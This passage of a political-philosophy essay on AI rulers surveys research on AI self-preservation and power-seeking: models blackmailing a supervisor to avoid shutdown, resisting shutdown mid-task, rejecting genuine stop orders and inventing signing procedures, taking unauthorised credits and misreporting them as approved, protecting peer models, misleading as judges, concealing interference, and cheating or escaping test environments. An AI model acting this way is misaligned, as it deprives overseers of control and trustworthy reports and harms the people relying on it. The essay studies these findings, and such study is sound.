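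Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compares property taxes and oil royalties in Colombian municipalities to test whether the source of a government's revenue affects its performance. Property tax revenue rises sharply when a national agency updates a town's register of property values. The agency updates different towns in different years, and mayors have little control over the timing. Oil royalties depend on the world price, which Colombia is too small to affect. Martínez could therefore compare increases in revenue that had little to do with how well a town was governed.

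Extra property tax revenue raised school enrolment, improved water quality and made it more likely that all poor residents had subsidised health insurance. The same amount in oil royalties did almost nothing, with effects at most a tenth as large, even though the law reserved royalties for education, health and water until towns met certain targets. Royalties also made it more likely that a national watchdog would find the mayor guilty of misconduct and remove him.

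This is strong evidence that governments can spend tax revenue and royalties very differently. It is weaker evidence for Olson's theory, because these mayors were elected, served a single four-year term and did not own the towns' tax revenue. Martínez thinks taxation makes voters more able or more willing to hold officials to account, and he finds tentative signs that people protest more about public services when they pay more tax. Replacing a corrupt mayor with an AI might help, because the AI would not steal the royalties, but it could still spend them badly if nobody was paying attention.

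### A state that no longer needs its people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could make every government less dependent on its people. They say governments serve citizens partly because of voting, but also because they have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The need for educated workers and motivated armies gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of the work, taxes on its profits funded the state and machines did the policing, a government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself. This could happen gradually, without any AI trying to seize power.

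The worked example supports part of this and suggests that automation could be worse than oil. An oilfield leaves people as productive as before, so a selfish ruler still gains from investing in them. Suppose instead that machines take over so much work that people can produce only a tenth as much as before with any given amount of public goods. The ruler would then cut his spending on public goods from 12.5 units to 0.125, and his subjects would keep 0.25 units instead of 25.

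Automation would also make a ruler's slight concern for its subjects less effective at restraining taxes. Taking a unit from subjects used to reduce their income by three, because higher taxes made them produce less. If their income came from machines that produced the same amount at any tax rate, taking a unit would reduce it by only one. The cathedral builder would then leave that unit with them only if it valued their income at least as highly as its cathedrals.

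History supports Kulveit and colleagues less clearly than they suggest, because rulers have often needed people's labour and enslaved them to get it. The Soviet state needed the peasants' grain and responded by taking away their farms. Being useful protects people mainly when they can withhold what the ruler needs. Olson compares a stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. A rancher treats cattle better than a wolf would, but few people would choose to be ruled that way.

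Kulveit and colleagues also explain why governments may want selfless officials. AI systems that humans successfully control "do not form independent power bases, engage in corruption, or challenge authority". An official with no private ambition or personal conviction would stay honest, but he would also obey a cruel order. Ottoman sultans wanted the Janissaries to be servants like this, but the Janissaries acquired interests of their own.

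But this doesn't favor human rulers over AI ones, because a president with automated factories and an automated army would need his citizens as little as an AI would. He would still breathe the same air as they do and might have friends among them, which would give him some reason to look after them, but those friends could be few. If automation goes far enough, either kind of ruler will treat people well only if it cares about them. Whether an AI cares depends on the goals it acquires in training.

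*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, accepts that states would have less incentive to serve citizens whose labour had no economic value. But it argues that power would probably end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, unless the AIs themselves had the wrong goals. People own the machines, so the income from them would still go to people. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it strengthens the class-interest objection to human rulers, because the few who kept power would share a position and no longer need anyone else. The reply also argues that handing decisions to an AI with the right goals could be a very good outcome, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. In a highly automated country, an AI that valued everyone's income would be a better ruler than such an elite, but the elite would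 probably choose the AI's goals.

In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could even be good from an impartial point of view. He points out that the aristocracy lost influence after the industrial revolution and few people regret it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the aristocrats' grandchildren could still find jobs and vote. People who had lost both their economic value and their political influence would have much less to fall back on.

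Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let this happen, and argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He cites the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may cope better than the United States. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, but they expect AI surveillance and policing to make it much harder. Jedlička is right that their account leaves out a long period in which people could still resist. However, he concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers, so his argument is most convincing about the years before automation is complete.

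*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) similarly urges governments to pass a tax on the use of AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The money could replace lost wages. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a state becomes the main distributor of wealth from AI, it gains economic power over the people it pays. A tax on AI would give the government another source of income that does not depend on its citizens, so they would need some other way to make sure it kept paying them.

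## Experiments on self-preservation and the pursuit of resources in AI models

In theory, an AI with almost any unfinished task has some reason to avoid removal and gather resources. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI models act on such reasons. The models are large language models working as agents, meaning they can send emails, edit files and run commands as well as answer questions. In a typical test, researchers give a model a job in an invented company where it can escape shutdown or gain resources by breaking the rules.

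A model that resists shutdown may only be trying to finish its assigned task, which would be a small-scale interest of office. It may instead value its own survival, which would be close to a personal interest. Or it may be imitating the many stories in which machines refuse to be switched off. A single act of resistance fits all three explanations, so the most informative experiments change one detail of the situation to test whether the behaviour changes too.

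### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the best-known test, a study of "agentic misalignment". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes one scenario in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models from other developers sometimes behaved similarly.

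Some versions of the scenario gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and others only threatened to replace it. This difference matters for the class-interest objection because a model that resists out of disagreement with the company's plans is like an official who stays on to stop a bad policy, while one that resists only because it faces replacement is more like an official who wants to keep his job.

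In one version, the emails said that the replacement had exactly the same goals and would perform better. A ruler that cared only about its work would step aside for such a successor, yet most of the models resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so their removal must be bad for it. Others doubted that the successor really had the same goals, and a few wrote that self-preservation was critical. A sincere ruler that finds fault with every possible successor would reason in the first two ways.

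Anthropic researchers later attributed much of this to imitation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. They think that when the model had to act by itself in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction, about how AIs behave. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the researchers gave it a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Claude's intended character, and on stories in which AIs behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

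This supports the suspicion that a machine could pick up a taste for power from human writing without having evolved one. It does not rule out the other explanations, because stories about well-behaved AIs might also weaken a real preference for survival. Imitation would still be harmful if it led an AI ruler to cling to office as rulers in books do.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that giving a model reasons for good behaviour worked better than only showing it the behaviour. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios, and its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

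Newer Claude models no longer show the blackmail rates measured in 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors. Anthropic did not train later models directly on such scenarios, so their scores are better evidence, though some of these models' training data may have included descriptions of the test.

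### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tried a simpler test without blackmail or a fictional company. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

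Those models had instructions to solve the problems and no clear instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, the resistance rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the researchers told it to put shutdown above everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, attributed much of the models' resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions. The models had to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, but the instructions didn't make clear enough which mattered more. When the DeepMind team told the models that shutdown came first and explained how to comply, three leading models stopped resisting altogether. They also complied when told that the researchers would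 wipe them and install a newer model, and when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted in both cases. A member of Palisade's team has agreed that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the original result.

This suggests that a clear rule about dismissal might work in a constitution for an AI ruler. But a ruler's task is never finished, so citizens would have to interrupt its work to switch it off, and a drive to complete tasks could keep it in office as effectively as a wish to survive.

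*Revisiting the shutdown problem* warns against concluding that AIs would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The test used one task, in which the models did no significant harm, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. These are good reasons to doubt predictions of disaster, but the class-interest objection can hold even if AIs do far less harm than that.

The wording of a model's instructions seems to matter in other tests too. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes Google DeepMind research from March 2026 on why models blackmail or deceive people to avoid shutdown. The researchers attributed this behavior to prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Without such language, the risk fell to almost nothing, and they noted that businesses almost never use it. But governments might use it. A constitution that told an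 AI ruler to protect the nation above all else would resemble the experimental prompts more than an ordinary office request does.

Models may also ignore an order to stop because they doubt it is genuine. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and sent them a security alert telling them to abandon their work. The alert included a code from the models' original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, mostly because they arrived as ordinary user messages and an attacker could have copied the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs and sometimes demanded a signed message, a procedure it had made up.

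Claude's suspicion was not absurd, and the researchers had no way to send the alert in the form it required. An AI ruler should not resign whenever somebody forges a dismissal letter. But if the ruler decides for itself which dismissals are genuine, it has a veto over its own removal, which it could use by mistake even if it had no wish to stay.

### Money, access and authority

Other experiments test whether models take resources or permissions they do not need or may not use. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was short of money. The model could either reduce the service and ask for an extension or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut was to use a more privileged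 account or interfere with a planned shutdown.

The researchers ran each task in eight versions, three times per model. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Google Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each, but a model that takes it 1.8 percent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of never doing so in 168 runs.

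In the basic version of the experiment, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that breaking the rules was the only way to finish, the number rose to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, and adding language about existential stakes made almost none. In versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it less often if it did not help with the task. This is good evidence that they pursued resources mainly to complete their assigned task.

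In most cases that the researchers could interpret, the model had tried the official procedure and read the relevant policy before breaking it. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the accounts later. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

An AI ruler would be in a similar position if an elected assembly refused to fund its clinics. If it took the money anyway, the assembly would lose control of spending, even though the ruler would gain nothing for itself and the clinics might be excellent. Honest reporting would at least let the assembly respond, but some models in the experiment did not report honestly. One Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Simple rules can help. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced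 shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

Azarm and colleagues found even less power-seeking in their simulated computer system. They defined it as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what a task required. After human reviewers checked the suspicious cases, 40 of 2,800 tasks, about 1.4 percent, still counted as power-seeking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 5.6 percent, but some of its apparent power-seeking looked more like confusion. It could see a list of future tasks and would start on the next one without waiting for instructions.

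In some runs, Azarm and colleagues warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 percent of their tests. If models valued survival, this should have increased power-seeking. The rate of power-seeking was 1 percent with the threat alone and 2 percent with no added pressure, though the difference may be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 reacted to the threat mostly by going back to fix tasks it had failed and openly explaining that it wanted to get above 70 percent. GPT-5.2 cheated more on the tests.

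Malcolm's argument for elections predicts something like the first reaction, since a politician who fears losing office has a reason to serve voters better. The second is like that of a politician who improves the economic figures without improving the economy. Both reactions came from the same threat, so the threat of dismissal would discipline an AI ruler only as well as citizens could check its work.

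The low average also combines easy tasks with hard ones, and governing consists mostly of hard ones. Power-seeking appeared in 1 percent of tasks that a model finished within five steps, but in 8.7 percent of those that took 16 to 20.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) uses a broader measure and finds a much higher rate. It tested whether agents stayed within the authority their users gave them, using 286 tasks based on real incidents. Four models exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. Ordinary pressures caused more overstepping than instructions from attackers. The agents overstepped about as often when no harm followed directly as when it did, so a test that looks only for damage would miss many cases.

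Overstepping of this kind is much less sinister than seizing power. The 19.2 percent figure is also not comparable with the rates in the other two tests. But overstepping is very relevant to government, where officials are supposed to have only the powers the law gives them. An AI that regularly did slightly more than citizens had authorised could expand its powers without wanting to. Asking the user before finishing helped agents stay within their authority. An AI ruler could likewise ask citizens, if it recognised which decisions were theirs.

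### Loyalty to other models

A ruling class looks after its members, and a model might protect other AIs even if it did not care about itself. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes experiments in which eight leading models protected other models from shutdown without being asked. In each scenario, a model had to evaluate another model or manage the files that stored it, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The models gave inflated scores, disabled shutdown mechanisms or copied the other model's files to safety.

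Kahn reports that in 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Models also protected others that had been uncooperative, though less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do work that would end in another model's shutdown and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

Commitment to an assigned task is a poor explanation here, because protecting the other model meant doing the task badly. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, said the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal. Concern for the model's own survival does not explain it well either. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 percent of trials when alone, but in 31 percent when another model was present. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its colleague would lose its partner.

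Song's team does not know why the models behaved like this. The researchers suggest two possible explanations, a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). The difference matters for the class-interest objection because solidarity among AIs would be a class interest in almost the traditional sense, while an aversion to harm would also extend to people.

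Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with four models, replacing the threatened AI with a human employee who is about to lose a job. They found no significant difference between how strongly the models protected people and AIs. They also confirmed that models protect colleagues more strongly when they trust them, although some of the rates they measured differed considerably from the original ones. Solidarity among AIs therefore seems a less likely explanation for the protection than a more general reluctance to see a colleague come to harm.

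That is less worrying than solidarity among machines, but it is still a problem for government. A ruler spends most of its time with ministers, advisers and other AI systems, and little with the people who depend on their work. If kindness kept it from dismissing a failing health minister, patients would suffer. An AI could become partial to its colleagues, much as the council of nine experts was partial to high earners, even if it felt no loyalty to AIs as a group.

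Models sometimes protect another model's values as well as its existence. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to judge whether a Claude model had followed its operator's instructions. In every example, the Claude model had refused on ethical grounds, for instance because the work would support mass surveillance, so the correct answer was no. Claude Opus 4.8 answered incorrectly 74 percent of the time when told that the correct answer would help train such refusals out of future models, but only 3 percent of the time when told that the incorrect answer would do so.

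The judge misled the people who relied on it in order to influence what later models would value, even though it had no obvious personal stake and many people would share its aim of preserving the refusals. An AI ruler that assessed possible successors could do the same, and citizens could then no longer choose a ruler with different values. A stricter definition of compliance largely solved the problem for Opus 4.8, which then answered correctly 92 percent of the time. Models from other developers made far fewer such errors in the original test, but this may be because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend. The result still somewhat supports Bentham's Bulldog's suggestion that models from rival developers should check each other.

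In another scenario, Lynch and colleagues gave models a research job at an AI company that was about to remove a model's ability to withdraw its consent to training. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Several other models also interfered, but nearly always told the team. An official who openly blocks a policy can be wrong, but the people in charge know there is a dispute to settle.

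Some models showed the opposite fault, excessive obedience. A fictional company founder asked agents to tidy up records that showed he had paid himself $35,000 before closing the business. DeepSeek V4 altered the records to hide evidence in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. None of these models stood to gain the money. When they altered the records, they in effect treated the founder, rather than the investors, as their human constituency. In some runs, GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors without the founder's knowledge.

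### Models that recognise a test

All this evidence depends on models behaving in tests much as they would elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent. That is far below the 2025 rates, but it means that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

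Models are also recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema complains that the card gives little idea of how recognition changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair because a model that is more careful in tests is much more worrying than one that merely notices them.

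Models that recognise a test do not always behave well. In 12 of the 20 runs at the fictional AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Some models may treat an obviously artificial situation as a game or a puzzle, in which case a test could make them look worse than they are. In the workplace tasks of *Instrumental Choices*, reviewers found only 11 runs in which a model clearly suspected a test, though a model can suspect one without writing it down. The model followed the rules in 10 of those 11 runs.

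Although blackmail rates have fallen, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after incidents involving the behaviour of models in cybersecurity tests. A blackmail rate of zero on one familiar test evidently does not establish how a model will behave in others.

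### From an afternoon's work to years in office

Even if a model never recognised that it was being tested, its situation in these experiments would be very different from a ruler's. Azarm and colleagues gave their models ten tasks in a row, each limited to 25 steps. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that their own tasks had no live users, lasting institutions or irreversible consequences. An AI ruler's work would involve all three, perhaps for decades.

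Even a low rate of overstepping adds up over many tasks. Suppose that an AI official oversteps once in every 70 tasks, the average that Azarm and colleagues found, and that its behaviour in one task does not affect the next. The chance that it oversteps at least once in 100 tasks is 1 − (69/70)¹⁰⁰, or about 76 percent. Most of these lapses would be minor, and a government with working courts and auditors could correct them. But lapses that weakened the courts and auditors would make later ones harder to correct.

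A short experiment cannot measure this gradual change. A researcher who watched a mamluk commander for an afternoon in 1376 would probably have seen a competent officer and no sign of what would happen to the land over the next century. AI rulers could also change a system slowly, even if each decision looked reasonable at the time.

The models in these experiments also had very little power. They could disable a control on one imaginary server, but they could not rewrite the law that required the control or appoint the people who enforced it. The results could therefore overstate or understate the danger of an AI ruler. A secure ruler would have no reason to blackmail a supervisor, but it might use its legal powers to reach the same end.

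Most of the models also had someone above them whose instructions defined what counted as misbehaviour. The simplest remedy in several experiments was to make those instructions clearer, which often worked very well. This remedy depends on the model accepting that somebody else is entitled to instruct it. An elected assembly could still tell an AI with a veto over legislation when to stop, but a supreme AI ruler would not be bound to obey anyone.

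## Experiments on the goals that training produces

How a supreme AI ruler governed would depend mostly on its learned goals, because it would have no superior to tell it what counts as misbehaviour. Learned goals are the goals and stable preferences that a model acquires in training, whether or not its designers intended them. Developers train a model on text and then on rewards, and then test it to find out what it prefers.

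### From human text to reward

In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word more likely next time. Nobody is trying to give the model values at this stage, but a model that can predict what a landlord or a football supporter will write next must have learned something about what such people want, and it can reproduce their loyalties in its own writing.

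Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had been trained only to predict text, produced sentences that favoured their supposed group and disparaged outsiders. So did some models with further training. A machine with no family or tribe can therefore pick up partiality from human writing, though completing sentences is very different from making government decisions, such as which town gets a hospital.

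After training a model to predict text, developers usually show it examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For conversation, the scores come from people who compare answers, or from AI judges that imitate those people or apply written principles. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer.

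Every score is a substitute for what the developers want. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Randomness, Not Representation* that training on human ratings tends to optimise for the raters' approval. AI judges make mistakes too. When Kutasov and colleagues were trying to stop Claude from misbehaving, they found that selecting training examples by an existing AI judge's scores worked worse than having another model pick out the examples without misconduct. They concluded that the first judge, like Claude at the time, was poor at identifying how an AI should act under temptation.

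A reward also differs from a salary because getting it need not be one of the model's goals. The training algorithm strengthens whatever produced the high score, which could have been any of several goals.

### A ruler that learns to raise the reports

Suppose developers train an AI ruler in simulated cities and reward it according to how satisfied citizens say they are on a scale from 0 to 10. One city has 1,000 people. 600 are content and report 8, while 400 have no clinic nearby and report 3, so the average is 6. The ruler can build a clinic that raises 100 of the unhappy people to 8, which brings the average to 6.5. Or it can move the survey to hours when half the unhappy people are at work, which brings the average among the 800 who still answer to 6.75.

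The second choice costs less and earns a higher reward, so training strengthens it. After thousands of simulated cities, the ruler may have acquired the goal of raising reported satisfaction. This goal serves no group of people. The unhappy citizens still have no clinic, the content ones are no better off, and the developers did not get the happy city they wanted.

More careful developers would make the survey impossible to manipulate in training. The ruler would then build clinics and appear to rule very well. But its behaviour would fit at least three goals: satisfied citizens, high survey figures, and the approval of the officials who read those figures. All three favour building clinics as long as the survey is accurate.

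Once in office, the ruler controls the statistical agency, and the three goals lead to different behaviour. If its goal is satisfied citizens, it keeps building clinics. If its goal is approval, it does whatever pleases the officials, who become its human constituency. If its goal is high figures, it changes the survey. Nobody could have told from its record in training which of these goals it had.

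### Trading lives in forced choices

Researchers can look for learned goals by making models choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions, and the models had to answer A or B. In one question, option A saved OpenAI's models from permanent deletion and option B saved a child from a terminal illness.

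The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They then looked for a set of values that would explain the answers. Their statistical model treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that an AI prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 1/2, for example, the AI should choose x about 84 percent of the time. The larger the AI model, the better a single set of values predicted its answers. The largest models had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, less than 1 percent of the time.

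To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome. They assumed that the value of N lives in a group is a × ln(N) + b, and estimated a and b for each group. If a is 1 for both Americans and Japanese people, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese people, ten American lives are worth one Japanese life, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

*Utility Engineering* found roughly that exchange rate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o also traded about ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. In a separate comparison, which measured wellbeing in years of healthy life, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The paper calls this "a degree of selfishness". If that is right, it contradicts the claim that a machine will be selfish only if somebody builds selfishness in, since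 OpenAI presumably did not try to.

Khan and colleagues repeated the country comparison with the same model, GPT-4o. When they offered a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, the model chose that option every time, for every pair of 11 countries. When they removed the option, it again ranked some countries above others. They concluded that such answers depend largely on how researchers ask the question.

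Their other experiments support this. They gave five models survey questions about values and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than people in different countries typically differ. In a simulated hiring task, asking for reasons before a rating often changed the rating considerably.

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. Some models always answer A when they have no preference, whichever outcome is labelled A. Swapping the order of the options turns these answers into a 50–50 split, so the method can detect indifference. GPT-4o's unequal ranking of countries remained after this correction. The model's preferences also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the language, the spelling or the labels on the options. But none of these checks let the model give a neutral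 answer, which was the change that mattered most in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

The two results are compatible if GPT-4o has a slight bias that it shows only when it has to choose. In the same way, many officials sincerely say that all applicants are equal but break ties in favour of people from their own town. A ruler cannot always decline to choose, for example when it has one rescue helicopter and two flooded towns. A fair ruler could toss a coin, but neither experiment gave the model that option.

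The evidence of selfishness is weaker than it first appears. GPT-4o put itself above an American in a forced choice, so the same doubt about forced choices applies. Khan and colleagues tested only countries, however, and GPT-4o might still have put itself first even if it had been allowed to answer "No preference". Imitation of fictional machines, which may explain much of the blackmail, could also explain why GPT-4o put itself first.

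In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models tended to dislike outcomes that would give an AI power by force, but models of all sizes moderately liked outcomes that would give it power without force. Larger models also disliked futures in which their own values had changed. They caution that this dislike does not show that models actively resist such changes.

Larger models also had more similar values, probably because developers train them on much of the same text. Models from rival developers may therefore share blind spots, which would undermine Bentham's Bulldog's plan to make them agree before they receive power.

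Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a small model's values by retraining it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger model played six American citizens, with ages, jobs and incomes taken from census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 percent on questions outside its training. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can deliberately train a model to represent a chosen group of people.

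The assembly contained no humans, only models imitating them, and Khan and colleagues found that models do this badly. They asked models to answer 180 survey questions as people from 15 countries would. The average distance between a model's answers and those of real people was about six times the average distance between people from different countries, and still almost twice that distance with prompts optimised for the task. On this evidence, a Brazilian's answers would be a better guide to Japanese opinion than those of a model imitating a Japanese person. A ruler trained on simulated citizens might therefore serve preferences that real citizens do not hold. Developers could avoid this by using an assembly of real people, though that would be slower and more expensive.

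### A taste for machine-written prose

A ruler can also show its preferences in whom it listens to. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour things that other models have described. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own descriptions of the same items. The same five models then chose between a human and a machine description of each item when deciding which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. The researchers presented every pair in both orders.

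People also made these choices, without knowing who or what had written each description. The table shows how often models and people chose the item with the machine-written description.

| Description written by | Item | Models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% |
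| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, so the smaller gaps may mean little, but the gap for products is much harder to dismiss. Laurito and colleagues warn that models in charge of important decisions could spread "implicit discrimination against humans as a class". Such discrimination would resemble a class interest, with machines as the ruling class. However, Laurito and colleagues leave the cause open, and the models might simply favor a certain style.

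If models favoured themselves, each would choose its own descriptions more often than the other models chose them. Żatuchin (2026) tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* by reanalysing 21,828 of the choices. After adjusting for the general appeal of each model's writing and each model's general liking for machine writing, the average advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points. Only 4 of 15 sets of descriptions were favoured most by the model that wrote them, and chance alone would produce about 3.

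Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. But the analysis uses public data, so anyone can repeat it. It covers only models released through 2024.

This result rules out a large preference for a model's own writing, but not solidarity among machines, because a model loyal to all AIs would also favour every AI's text about equally. Researchers can separate style from loyalty by keeping the text the same and changing only the author's name. When they do this with literary writing, models mark down work labelled as machine-written, even more than people do, whereas a class that looked after its members would favour it. Models also protect human colleagues about as strongly as AI ones. Together, these findings make shared taste a more likely explanation than loyalty.

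Żatuchin also cites studies in which AI judges favoured models from their own family (models that share a developer or lineage) by 3 to 12 points. Related models tend to write alike, so a stylistic preference might explain this as well.

Such a preference could harm citizens even if it involved no loyalty. Suppose an AI ruler reads petitions and can grant only one of two equally good requests. If it judges them as the models judged product descriptions, it will usually choose a petition written with a chatbot over one written without help. The ruler would then unintentionally favour people who can use AI well. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of buying such help a "gate tax". This would be a mild form of class rule, since anyone with access to a chatbot could join the favoured class. But if everyone did, the petitions would sound much the same, and the ruler might learn less about each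 citizen's particular problems.

Some models in Żatuchin's data also showed a preference that serves no group, often choosing according to the order of the descriptions. One model chose the first description 92 percent of the time in one set of comparisons, while another chose the second about 90 percent of the time. An official who awarded contracts this way would be neither selfish nor loyal to anyone, but contractors would soon learn to exploit the preference by getting their names into the favored position on the list.

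### Cheating for the score

A model that rearranges a survey to earn a higher reward is doing what researchers call reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the job the score is supposed to measure. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

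Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their cheating rates over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

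OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9 and 62.8 percent. These differences suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating, since even Google's two models had very different rates.

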